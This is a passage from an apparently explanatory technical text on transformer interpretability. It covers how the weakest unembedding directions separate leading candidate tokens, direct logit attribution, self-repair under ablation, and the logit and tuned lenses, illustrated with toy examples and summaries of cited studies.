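Real unembedding matrices have few directions, if any, that are entirely unread. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts, ranks directions from the most strongly read to the least. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the unembedding vectors, centred by subtracting their average. The decomposition is

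W = σ₁ a₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ a₂ v₂ᵀ + … + σ_d a_d v_dᵀ

The vectors v₁ to v_d are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the space of u. Moving u by one unit along v_i changes the logits by σ_i a_i, where a_i is a unit vector with one entry per token. The singular value σ_i gives the size of the change, and a_i gives its pattern across tokens. The square of σ_i equals the sum of (w_t · v_i)² over all tokens, so σ_i is large when the token vectors are widely spread along v_i and small when they all have nearly the same coordinate there.

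Suppose a model's vocabulary has four tokens, with unembedding vectors "cup" at (3, 0.5), "glass" at (3, −0.5), "river" at (−3, 0.5) and "seven" at (−3, −0.5). The horizontal direction has a singular value of 6 and the vertical direction has a singular value of 1. Discarding the vertical direction would simplify the model, but it would also give "cup" and "glass" identical logits, because the contrast direction between them is (0, 1). After "She poured the milk into the", the horizontal component of the final vector rules out "river" and "seven", and the vertical component decides between "cup" and "glass".

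Xu tested whether real models resemble this example, using two measures of what happens when u changes. Let δz be the resulting list of logit changes, with its average over the vocabulary subtracted. The logit distance is the squared length of that list,

D = ‖δz‖²

and the prediction change K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old probabilities p to the new ones p′, which is the sum of p_t log(p_t / p′_t). For small changes K is close to the Fisher term,

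F = ½ Var_p(δz)

which is half the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability.

Suppose a model splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass", and a change raises one logit by ε and lowers the other by ε. The sum of the squared logit changes is D = ε² + ε² = 2ε². The probability-weighted average logit change is zero and each squared deviation is ε², so the variance is ε² and F, which is half the variance, is ε²/2. If the same change is made to the logits of two tokens with almost no probability, D is still 2ε² but F is close to zero.

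The general relation is clearest in terms of gaps. D is the sum, over all pairs of tokens, of the squared change in the gap between them, divided by the size of the vocabulary. Multiplying each squared change by the product of the two tokens' probabilities instead gives 2F. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion pairs of tokens, so in D the contest between "cup" and "glass" is one term among 8 billion, while in F it can be nearly the whole sum. (Up to a constant factor, D is also the squared length of the change under the causal inner product, which Park, Choe and Veitch proposed for comparing concepts.)

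In the four-token model, starting from u = (2, 0.1) and ignoring the constraint on its length, two moves of equal size give very different results:

| Change to u | Logit of "cup" | Logit of "glass" | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.05 | 5.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 along the strong direction | 6.65 | 6.55 | 1.44 | 0.000004 |
| 0.2 down the weak direction | 5.95 | 6.05 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

The move along the weak direction has a logit distance 36 times smaller, yet it is the one that makes "glass" the winner.

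### What the weakest directions do in real models

Xu ran the test on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 1.7-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models. Each model processed 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens. Xu sorted each model's singular directions by singular value into twenty bands of equal size, so the bottom band holds the weakest 5% of directions (205 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Xu computed the average state from 512 of the documents. In each of the other 1,024, Xu replaced the part of u in one band with its average, which removed anything specific to that document from the band. The normalisation scale stayed fixed, so the experiment excluded the route through which entropy neurons act.

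Any replacement changes the prediction somewhat, so for comparison Xu made the same kind of replacement in eight random subspaces for each document. Each subspace had as many directions as the band, and Xu rescaled each random change to the length of the band's change.

Replacing the bottom band moved the logits much less than the random changes did, with an average D 0.09 to 0.29 times as large. But in all ten models, K and the increase in loss were several times larger than under the random changes. The top token changed in 25–48% of documents, compared with 10–29% under the random changes.

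Dividing F by D gives the prediction change per unit of logit distance, and Xu's consequence spectrum is this ratio for each band relative to random changes. It stays within about a factor of two of random across most of the twenty bands, then rises steeply over the last few. The bottom band has the highest value in every model, roughly 12 to 38 times random. A small D alone does not produce this peak, because for a single direction both F and D contain σ_i², which cancels and leaves ½ Var_p(a_i). The ratio therefore depends only on how much the probable tokens differ in the pattern a_i.

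Removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band in nine of the ten models, despite the bottom band's high ratio. The increases ranged from 0.60 to 1.75 nats for the top band and from 0.17 to 1.23 nats for the bottom band. An increase of one nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7. The top band has this effect because it changes the logits by a large amount.

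The results also vary considerably between documents. Changes to the bottom band altered predictions more per unit of logit distance than the random controls did in 83–93% of documents. They produced a larger total prediction change in only 47–68%, because they move the logits much less. The median document showed almost no difference in loss between the bottom band and the random controls, while the tenth of documents with the largest excess loss accounted for at least 63% of the total excess. Averages over documents therefore mostly reflect a minority that depends heavily on these directions.

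### Why the leading candidates differ there

To see what distinguishes that minority, Xu measured the share of the squared length of the contrast direction between the top two tokens that lies in each band. A random direction would have 5% in the bottom band. The contrast between the top two tokens had several times that, and the contrast between two tokens picked uniformly from the vocabulary had less. The extra loss closely tracked the bottom band's share. It was near or below zero in groups of documents where the share averaged under 5%, and rose only above that level.

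Most of this pattern holds for common tokens in general. When Xu drew pairs at random in proportion to how often the model predicts them, their share was 7 to 11 times that of uniformly drawn pairs. The actual leading pair's share was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the frequency-matched pairs. Common tokens therefore tend to be close together along the strong directions and to differ along the weak ones, and the context contributes less.

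The band of weakest directions helps to separate "cup" from "glass" in the milk example, but it also helps to keep both ahead of less likely tokens. In Xu's breakdown of the extra prediction change, probability that moved between the top two tokens accounted for 27–51%, probability that moved between that pair and all other tokens for 44–64%, and changes among the other tokens for the rest. When replacing the band changed the top token, the runner-up took over less often than under random changes in eight of the ten models.

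A transplant gives more direct evidence about the pair. Suppose the model ranks "cup" first and "glass" second in one document, and "glass" first in another. Xu replaced the first document's bottom-band component with the second's and measured how far the gap between "cup" and "glass" moved towards its value in the donor. In nine models the median replacement closed 15–54% of the difference, beyond what random replacements of equal length achieved. In Qwen3-8B the figure was 13%, with an interval that included zero. The donor's top token became the prediction in 48–66% of cases, compared with 22–40% for random replacements. The transfer was about as large as the share of the contrast direction predicts, so the experiment confirms the geometry but gives no evidence of an additional mechanism. Donors chosen at random produced no selective shift between the two candidates, because such a donor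 typically gives both almost no probability and its state therefore contains little information about the choice between them.

If the bottom band matters because a few tokens hold most of the probability, its advantage over random changes should disappear at high temperatures, where the probabilities are nearly equal. At T = 0.5 its K was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of random changes. At T = 8 the ratio had fallen to 0.09 to 0.30, almost exactly the ratio for D. That agreement follows from the algebra, because F at a very high temperature counts all pairs of tokens equally, as D does. The measurements also show roughly where the ratio falls below 1, since the band still has the larger effect at moderate temperatures.

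### What happens when the weak directions are cut

Engineers who compress a matrix often keep the directions with the largest singular values, because this gives the closest approximation to the original. Xu tested this on the unembedding by removing 5, 10 or 20% of the directions without retraining. At every level, removing the weakest directions raised the loss more than removing random ones in all ten models. At 20%, the additional loss was 0.11 to 1.24 nats.

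Ranking the same directions by their expected effect on F, computed once on the 512 calibration documents, fixed the problem. At 20%, removal by this ranking did 0.07 to 0.28 nats less damage than random removal, and the directions it picked overlapped with the earlier set by at most 27%. A third method did even better in most models without using the probabilities, so compression does not have to take them into account. This method minimises the error in the logits on real states, so it considers both how much the states vary along each direction and how strongly the unembedding reads that direction. Ranking directions by singular value alone is a mistake because the unembedding matrix does not show where the states will lie.

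The main result held in nearly every other condition Xu tried, including earlier positions in the text, program code and two instruction-tuned models. In 56 combinations of model, text and position, the equal-length comparison failed once, for Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code. The range of conditions is still narrow, since the largest models had 8 billion parameters, no text was longer than 128 tokens, and the instruction-tuned models read plain text instead of chats. Replacing part of a state with an average can create states that no real prompt would produce. Retraining after compression might recover some of the lost accuracy.

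### Unread directions and weakly read ones

Xu's bottom band and the directions used by entropy neurons overlap less than their shared position at the end of the same ranking suggests. In GPT-2 Small, the last dozen singular values drop sharply to nearly zero. In Xu's ten models, the values decline smoothly into the bottom band, where their average square is still 31–41% of the average over all directions, so the unembedding still reads most of that band, though weakly. This difference may also explain why the normalisation scale accounts for less of the entropy neurons' effect in Pythia than in GPT-2.

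Only the two Qwen models have directions in the band that the unembedding barely reads, two in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B. These directions contain about 40% of the squared length of the band's change, so they dilute the comparison with random changes. Leaving them out raised K from 3.5 to 7.7 times random in Qwen3-8B, and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in Qwen3-1.7B.

A change can affect the logits directly and through the normalisation scale at the same time. Xu compared the two routes by letting the scale adjust after each change, as it would in the running model. This multiplied the band's K, relative to random changes, by only 1.00 to 1.21. The direct effect therefore accounts for most of the result for the bottom band as a whole, but a neuron that writes to the directions in the band that the unembedding reads least can still act mainly through the scale.

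Cancedda had studied nearly the same band in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), using LLaMA-2 models without vocabulary centring. The "dark signals" of the title are the parts of the residual stream that lie in weakly read directions. Cancedda removed them after one layer at a time and compared the resulting loss with the loss from removing random subspaces of the same dimension. After the final layers, removing the band raised the loss more than removing random subspaces did, which agrees with Xu. Cancedda did not match the random changes in length, so the larger effect could have come from a longer change, but the equal-length controls rule that out.

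Cancedda concluded that the band mainly supports attention sinks inside the network. A sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives much of the attention in many heads, whatever the text is about. Baroni and colleagues found that in an original GPT-2 model the first token received at least 30% of the attention in 55% of heads. Signals in the band affect the prediction through later layers, but projecting them directly onto the unembedding would make them look unimportant.

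Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *HARP*, a method for detecting false answers. They removed the weakest 5% of directions in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B and reported that the tokens chosen by greedy decoding kept their top rankings. They therefore call the other 95% a semantic subspace, which determines the output, and the weakest 5% a reasoning subspace, which has little influence on it.

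Xu repeated the removal on web text in Llama-3.1-8B, using directions computed as Hu and colleagues did, from the stored matrix without the normalisation weights. The top token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain why the two studies disagree, but neither tested this. Confident answers don't obviously explain it, because in Xu's main experiment the extra loss was greatest when the original prediction was most concentrated.

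The apparent effect of removing this subspace also depends on the statistic used. In Qwen3-8B the subspace contains 69% of the squared length of the final state, so removing it is a drastic change. The original top token stayed first in a slightly larger share of documents than after random removals, but its median rank fell to 37,732, compared with 1,110 after random removals.

The weakest directions did help detect false answers. With Qwen-2.5-7B, a detector trained on them scored 84.0 on the question set NQ Open, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while one trained on randomly chosen singular directions scored 67.6. Hu and colleagues attribute this to traces of reasoning that never reach the output. Xu's results suggest another possible explanation, that these directions show how the leading candidates compare, which would also help identify doubtful answers. The detector's success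 is consistent with both explanations.

### Where the states vary

The residual vectors a network produces have their own pattern of variation, which the singular values of the unembedding matrix don't describe. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied this pattern in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda first removes the component of each residual vector along the unembedding vector of the model's top token, which the paper calls the prediction direction. From the remainder, Guda takes the few directions in which it varies most across prompts, then the next few. The prediction direction and both sets of directions make up what Guda calls the prediction interface, and everything else is the complement.

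The interface is small compared with the residual stream. On questions with one-token answers, its first group of high-variance directions had an effective dimension of about 4 and its second about 10.5 in instruction-tuned models. Neither figure grew as the residual stream widened from 2,880 to 8,192 coordinates. On open-ended prompts the first figure rose to 13.6, which was also unrelated to width. These counts depend heavily on the prompts. The 224 questions were 16 rewordings of each of 14 originals, which limits how many ways the states could differ.

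Guda also found that the prediction direction is almost perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance, with average angles of 84 to 87 degrees across layers, and interprets this as a sign that models keep background variation away from the readout. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about one degree of perpendicular. On the one-token questions, the angle fell to 73 degrees at the final layer, so the directions were much more closely aligned than chance would predict. The prediction direction also depends on the arbitrary origin of the token vectors, while a contrast direction does not.

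Disrupting the directions with the most variance changed the output immediately, and disrupting the next group changed it several tokens later. The complement was also necessary for generation, although each of its directions is only weakly aligned with the current prediction. Guda found that the effect of the vector's component in the complement depends on the component's direction and not its length, which fits the role of normalisation in each layer.

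But variance is a poor guide to which directions the readout uses. When Xu replaced the bottom band with an equally large subspace along which the final states vary most, F per unit of D was only 0.4 to 2.5 times the random baseline. Shortly before the final state, the weak directions in the bottom band contained 1.5 to 6.6 times their proportional share of the variance, and the top band also had more than its share.

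Whether an unread component matters depends on where in the network it occurs. In a middle layer, later attention and feed-forward layers can still turn it into something the unembedding reads, and later positions can use it through attention. This is how Cancedda's dark signals and Guda's complement can be essential to the output while barely affecting the logits computed from that layer. After the last layer, only the readout uses r. A component along which all token vectors are the same can then affect only the normalisation scale, and a weakly read component matters to the extent that the leading tokens' vectors differ along it.

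## How each layer adds to the gap

The residual stream after the last layer is the sum of what each component wrote to it. The readout takes a dot product with that sum, so the gap between two tokens' logits is also a sum, with one term for each component. Researchers call the calculation of these terms direct logit attribution.

Each attention part consists of several heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs are added together. Let c_i be the output of component i, where the components are the starting vector x₀, every head and every feed-forward part. The term for component i in the gap between tokens a and b is

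g_i = (w_a − w_b) · (c_i − c̄_i) / s(r)

For LayerNorm, c̄_i is the average of the output's coordinates, and for RMSNorm it is zero. The scale s(r) is computed from the complete residual stream, so it is the same in every term. The terms and the bias difference b_a − b_b add up exactly to the gap. Any constant bias vectors inside the layers count as one more component.

A one-layer toy model with RMSNorm and no biases has the unembedding vectors (2, 1) for "cup" and (1, 2) for "glass", so the contrast direction is (1, −1). After "She poured the milk into the", the model's components write the vectors below, which add up to r = (7, 1), with a scale of 5.

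| Component | Output | Added to "cup" | Added to "glass" | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Head 1 | (4, 0) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Head 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Feed-forward part | (3, −2) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The starting vector raises the logit for "cup", but it raises the logit for "glass" by more, so the lead of "cup" shrinks. Unlike the last column, the two middle columns depend on the arbitrary choice of origin for the token vectors.

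### A choice between two names

The best-known application is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task, called indirect object identification, is to continue with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit gap between the correct name and the repeated one averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

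Wang and colleagues traced most of this gap to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Four others bring this information to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name into the residual stream.

Wang and colleagues identified the name movers with a form of activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. They copied from a prompt with the same sentence frame but three unrelated names. The copied value could reach the logits directly or through later feed-forward layers, but not through other heads. Patching a name mover sharply reduced the gap. Patching either of two heads in the last two layers increased it, because what those heads write lowers the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and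 colleagues speculate that these negative heads limit the loss when the model is wrong, much as entropy neurons do.

Their account implies that the model should do worse if "Mary" is repeated too. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the average gap fell to 1.23 and the wrong name had the higher logit in 23% of cases. When the extra sentence was about "John", that error occurred in only 0.4% of cases.

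Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, looked for the simplest model that can do the task. The model had a vocabulary of six names and two markers, a residual stream with eight coordinates, and no feed-forward parts or normalisation. With one layer and one head, it gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 50%, but with two heads it chose the correct name every time.

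The output of one head lies closest to the sum of the two names' vectors, and the output of the other lies closest to their difference. The dot product of the sum, w_a + w_b, with the contrast direction, w_a − w_b, is ‖w_a‖² − ‖w_b‖², which is zero when the vectors have equal lengths. The "sum" head can therefore raise both names' logits above those of the other four without changing the gap between the two, while the "difference" head determines which of the two is higher. The division is not perfect, because the "difference" head's output also has a component along the sum.

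Removing a head from this model changes the gap by exactly that head's term, because the heads are in the same layer and only a linear readout follows. The model's score is perfect, but it covers only the 60 possible sequences, all of which Adhikari used in training. The result shows that two heads are enough for the task, while GPT-2 Small, trained on ordinary text, uses a longer chain of steps.

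### From components back to input tokens

A head's output is also a sum, with one term for each position the head reads from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives the formula for what each source position contributes through each head, leaving out normalisation. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to the gap between two words. When GPT-2 Small chose between "has" and "have", the paper's method identified "report", the noun the verb had to agree with.

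In later layers, however, the vector at the position of "report" also contains information from other tokens, so Ferrando and colleagues estimate how much of each vector comes from each input token and multiply these shares through the layers. Suppose the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". If the input token "upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, the method attributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 of those 14 logits to "upon".

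They tested the method on the name task and on sentence pairs in which a known word determines the grammatical choice. It ranked the decisive words higher than gradient-based or word-deletion methods did. Estimating the mixture helped most when the decisive word was far from the prediction.

This agreement with grammar makes the explanations plausible, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on those words. The totals for input tokens also cover only the attention terms, and the method takes the attention weights as given. In the name task, the method can credit "Mary" for the part that the name movers copy, but it misses the second "John", which affects where those heads attend.

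### Why removing a component has a different effect

The table for the toy model is an exact account of one run, but a component's term can differ from the effect of removing that component. Removing head 1 leaves every other component's output unchanged, but it changes r to (3, 1) and reduces the scale from 5 to 2.24. The gap therefore falls from 1.2 to 0.89, a drop of 0.31. Subtracting the head's term of 0.8 would give a gap of 0.4, because that keeps the scale at 5.

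Errors of this size also occur in real models. Baroni and colleagues calculated every GPT-2 Small head's term for the correct next token. They subtracted the head's output from r, recomputed the scale and measured how far the logit moved. On average, the two figures differed by 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% interval of 30–66%.

The error usually goes in one direction. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) examined one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text reduced the scale on 91% of those tokens, and setting the output to zero reduced it on all of them. A smaller scale enlarges the remaining terms. Across models, this restored roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as only a rough indication.

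Attribution also leaves out a component's effects through later layers. The four heads that steer the name movers away from "John" have a large effect on the gap, but little of it is direct. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found late heads in a Gemma model with direct terms of zero. Disabling these heads still changed the lead of the sign the model wrote, because they act through later feed-forward parts.

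A large term can be equally misleading if later components cancel it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in a four-layer model with 512 coordinates. They measured how much of one first-layer head's output remained in the residual stream at each later point, and nearly all of it was still there after the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of it. When the researchers excluded the early head's output from the inputs that determine what these six heads write, 91% of it survived the third layer's attention, compared with 12% in a normal run.

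This erasure produces large terms with opposite signs. The part of the erasing heads' output that depended on the early head cancelled about 61% of the early head's contribution to the gap between the model's top two predictions.

Janiak and colleagues also built prompts for which attribution gives the early head a large role, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model favours "bottom" over "top" by 1.07, and the head appears to contribute to this lead. Yet when they gave the head unrelated text as input, its term stayed the same. The same change strongly affected the terms of four other heads. The early head was therefore adding a fixed push towards "bottom" regardless of the prompt's content. The study covers one head in one small model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

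### Later components that compensate

Removing a component can also change the outputs of the components after it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the gap between the names fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, supplied most of it. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 had learned to compensate this way from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between attention layers in models trained without dropout, which weakens that explanation.

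Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of ordinary text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 when its output is replaced, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

Part of this comes from components that were already counteracting the head before it was removed. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the gap and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head eliminates both effects, so the gap falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in the last feed-forward part of several models. In Llama-7B, the most active of them restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in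 over 40% of cases. The neurons that did this varied with the prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model they gradually changed the activation of one or two neurons that carry much of the answer. Let λ = 1 be the normal activation and λ = −1 its value for the opposite statement. They modelled the contribution of a later component as

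E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal in the normal run and opposes it less as the signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after a loss would instead produce a flat line followed by a rise.

Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well. In the name task with GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes. These results are good evidence that much apparent repair is the release of existing opposition. The evidence for a single mechanism is weaker, because three of the ten heads did not fit, and the main experiment used one task and components chosen for their links to words about truth.

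Gupta and colleagues divided the compensation in the name task into its parts. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) holds the scale at its original value in every term and writes the fall in the gap as

H = D − R − B − N

D is the total of the removed terms, R is the reduction in suppression by heads that oppose the predicted name, B is the change in the terms of all other components, and N is the remainder, which comes from the new scale. Removing the ten heads with the largest terms in GPT-2 XL caused the rest of the model to restore 0.97 logits. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other components for 0.51, and the new scale for the remaining 0.14 or so.

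How much of the compensation comes from the scale depends on the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to the scale. They swapped one natural activation for another, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting whole heads usually does.

The amount of compensation also depends on model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed terms worth 0.5 logits, the gap grew slightly in Pythia-410M but fell by 0.38 in Pythia-12B. The suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model can recover less by reducing that suppression. Other heads in the larger model still compensate. In a separate test that removed 0.85 logits from the 12B model, the gap fell by 0.58, and by 0.88 when the researchers held the main compensating heads at their original outputs.

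### What activation patching can settle

Activation patching reruns the rest of the model after the replacement, so its result includes indirect effects, erasure and the change of scale. Janiak and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside direct attribution. Even with patching, the gap may barely change either because a component is unimportant or because it is important but other components compensate for it. Holding later heads at their original outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did, separates these two cases.

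The result also depends on what replaces the output. Setting an output to zero can create a state that no prompt would produce. In one of Rushing and Nanda's examples, zeroing a head that supported the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit, purely by changing the scale. Ahmad and colleagues show that zeroing an activation and replacing it with an average remove different amounts of signal, and that the amounts vary between prompts.

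Testing components one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other. Wang and colleagues checked their 26-head circuit by removing the same sets of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the resulting gaps. The two gaps were close for most sets, but a targeted search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original gap. The circuit therefore leaves out components that can influence the choice of token.

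### Making the attribution exact

Baroni and colleagues eliminated the shared-scale problem by removing GPT-2's normalisation steps one after another during retraining, which produced models with a fixed scale. In their version of GPT-2 Small, each head's term equals its direct effect, so the error falls from 49% to zero. Retraining with normalisation left in place gave an error of 58%, which confirms that the improvement came from removing normalisation.

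On filtered text, the four retrained models had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than that of the best comparison model. They were also overconfident. On an unfiltered collection, very few sequences raised the average loss of GPT-2 XL from 2.4 to 130. A retrained model is only similar to the original, so an attribution that is exact for one may not be correct for the other.

Fixing the scale does not make the effects through later layers linear. Baroni and colleagues tested this with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of many patches at once. On the name task, the estimates were no more accurate without normalisation, which the researchers had expected to be a main source of error. The other nonlinear parts of the network are therefore the likely cause of the errors.

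*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses those interactions without retraining. In a network with two blocks, the second block reads the starting vector plus the first block's output. If both blocks were linear, the network would split exactly into four paths: one that skips both blocks, one through each block alone, and one through both. With L blocks there would be 2^L paths. Nonlinear blocks prevent this split because their response to a sum differs from the sum of their responses to each part.

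A jet expansion approximates a nonlinear block with Taylor series, which are polynomials that match a function near a chosen point. It uses one series for each part of the block's input and combines them with weights. The resulting paths and a remainder add up to the model's output exactly, but only because the method defines the remainder as whatever the paths leave out. The remainder is zero in a linear network but generally persists in a transformer, even with higher-order polynomials. Different choices of points and weights give different paths, so a path's contribution depends on the choice of expansion.

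For one sentence in GPT-Neo 2.7B, the paths alone gave logits with a cosine similarity of 0.993 to the model's own, and the same top token at every position. Averages over 100 sentences were also high for several models. But a cosine of 0.993 leaves a perpendicular component about 12% as long as the vector of logits, which could easily decide between two tokens with similar logits. The paths explain a choice between two tokens only if the remainder contributes little to the gap between their logits, and a cosine over the whole vocabulary does not measure that.

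## Reading the competing tokens at earlier layers

Direct attribution splits the final score gap between two tokens into contributions from individual components. A lens instead takes the residual stream at an earlier layer, when only some components have written to it, and computes token scores from that partial sum. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of the gap across the network's depth. The three lenses in common use compute scores from the same vector differently and can put the curve's zero crossing at different layers, so a crossing in one lens does not establish where the model's output was determined.

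### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the oldest of the three, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Write r_ℓ for the residual stream at the last position after layer ℓ, so that r_L is the final r. The logit lens applies the model's own readout to it:

z_t(ℓ) = w_t · u_ℓ + b_t, where u_ℓ = (r_ℓ − r̄_ℓ) / s(r_ℓ)

This shows which token would win if the later layers added nothing. In the one-layer toy model from the previous section, with "cup" at (2, 1) and "glass" at (1, 2), the gap between them develops as follows:

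| Read after | Residual stream | Attribution terms so far | Logit-lens gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 2) | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| Attention part | (4, 3) | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Feed-forward part | (7, 1) | 1.2 | 1.20 |

"Glass" leads at the start, and "cup" overtakes it after the attention part. The last two columns differ because attribution divides every term by the final scale, 5, while the lens divides by the scale of the partial sum. Both scales are positive, so in a model without biases the two columns always have the same sign. A logit-lens crossing in such a model is therefore the point where the running total of direct contributions changes sign.

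The method worked surprisingly well on the 48-layer version of GPT-2. The top tokens in the middle layers were often wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", they included "oreceptor" before the model's prediction became "oregressive". The final prediction was usually among the top candidates by the middle layers, even when it was not yet first.

Some answers appeared much later. One prompt defined "plasma" as a state of matter and then began a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly repeated "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. Because "plasma" was already in the prompt, its late rise shows when the word reached the last position in readable form, not when the information became available to the network.

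### Why the final readout may not fit an early vector

As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at each layer. Each layer would have the same information, but multiplying an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix would give nonsense. Two features of transformers discourage this. Layers add to the residual stream, so a vector keeps its coordinates unless a layer changes them, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither guarantees that early and late layers use the same coordinates.

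In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B on a sample text. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the current input token in more than half the layers.

They also measured whether the lens favours some tokens regardless of context. For each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the model's average final probabilities. The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the average final probabilities of two separate models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, is 0.0068 bits.

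Part of the trouble is the assumption that later layers add nothing. Suppose the toy model's feed-forward part writes (−1, 1) on average over many prompts. Adding this average to the stream after the attention part turns (4, 3) into (3, 4), and "glass" leads again. Zero and the average are both estimates of what the feed-forward part will write, but they put different tokens in the lead. On this prompt the feed-forward part writes (3, −2), so "cup" wins.

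The directions can also change between layers. Suppose a middle layer produces (3, 3, 2), where the unembedding ignores the third coordinate, and a later layer adds (1, −1) to the first two coordinates for each unit of the third. The logit lens gives a tie at the middle layer, but the third coordinate already encodes the lead of "cup". A method that accounted for the later conversion could recover that lead.

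Belrose and colleagues found signs of such drift in Pythia-12B by comparing the covariance of the residual stream's coordinates across layers. Two coordinates with extreme variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. After they removed these two coordinates, the covariance changed gradually with depth, but often sharply at the last layer.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. It multiplies the vector by a matrix A_ℓ, adds a constant vector e_ℓ, and then applies the logit lens to the result:

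r_ℓ → A_ℓ r_ℓ + e_ℓ

Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained A_ℓ and e_ℓ to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities. The constant e_ℓ replaces the assumption that later layers add nothing, and the matrix A_ℓ converts this layer's coordinates into the final layer's. The tuned lens thus shows the best prediction of the model's output that a linear correction can make from this layer's vector.

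On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens gave predictions that were much closer to the model's final predictions than those of the logit lens, and far less biased. A correction learned for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger when the two layers' patterns of variation were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss), which supports the idea that the learned matrix corrects for drift in the representation between layers.

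The lens can predict the model's output well while using different information than the model does. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's own vectors. These directions also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output. This is evidence that the lens and the model use some of the same information, but the lens can still rely on correlations. If a certain kind of sentence nearly always ends in "cup", the lens will learn to predict "cup" from any sign of that kind of sentence, whether or not the network has begun to compare "cup" with "glass".

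### Three phases across the layers

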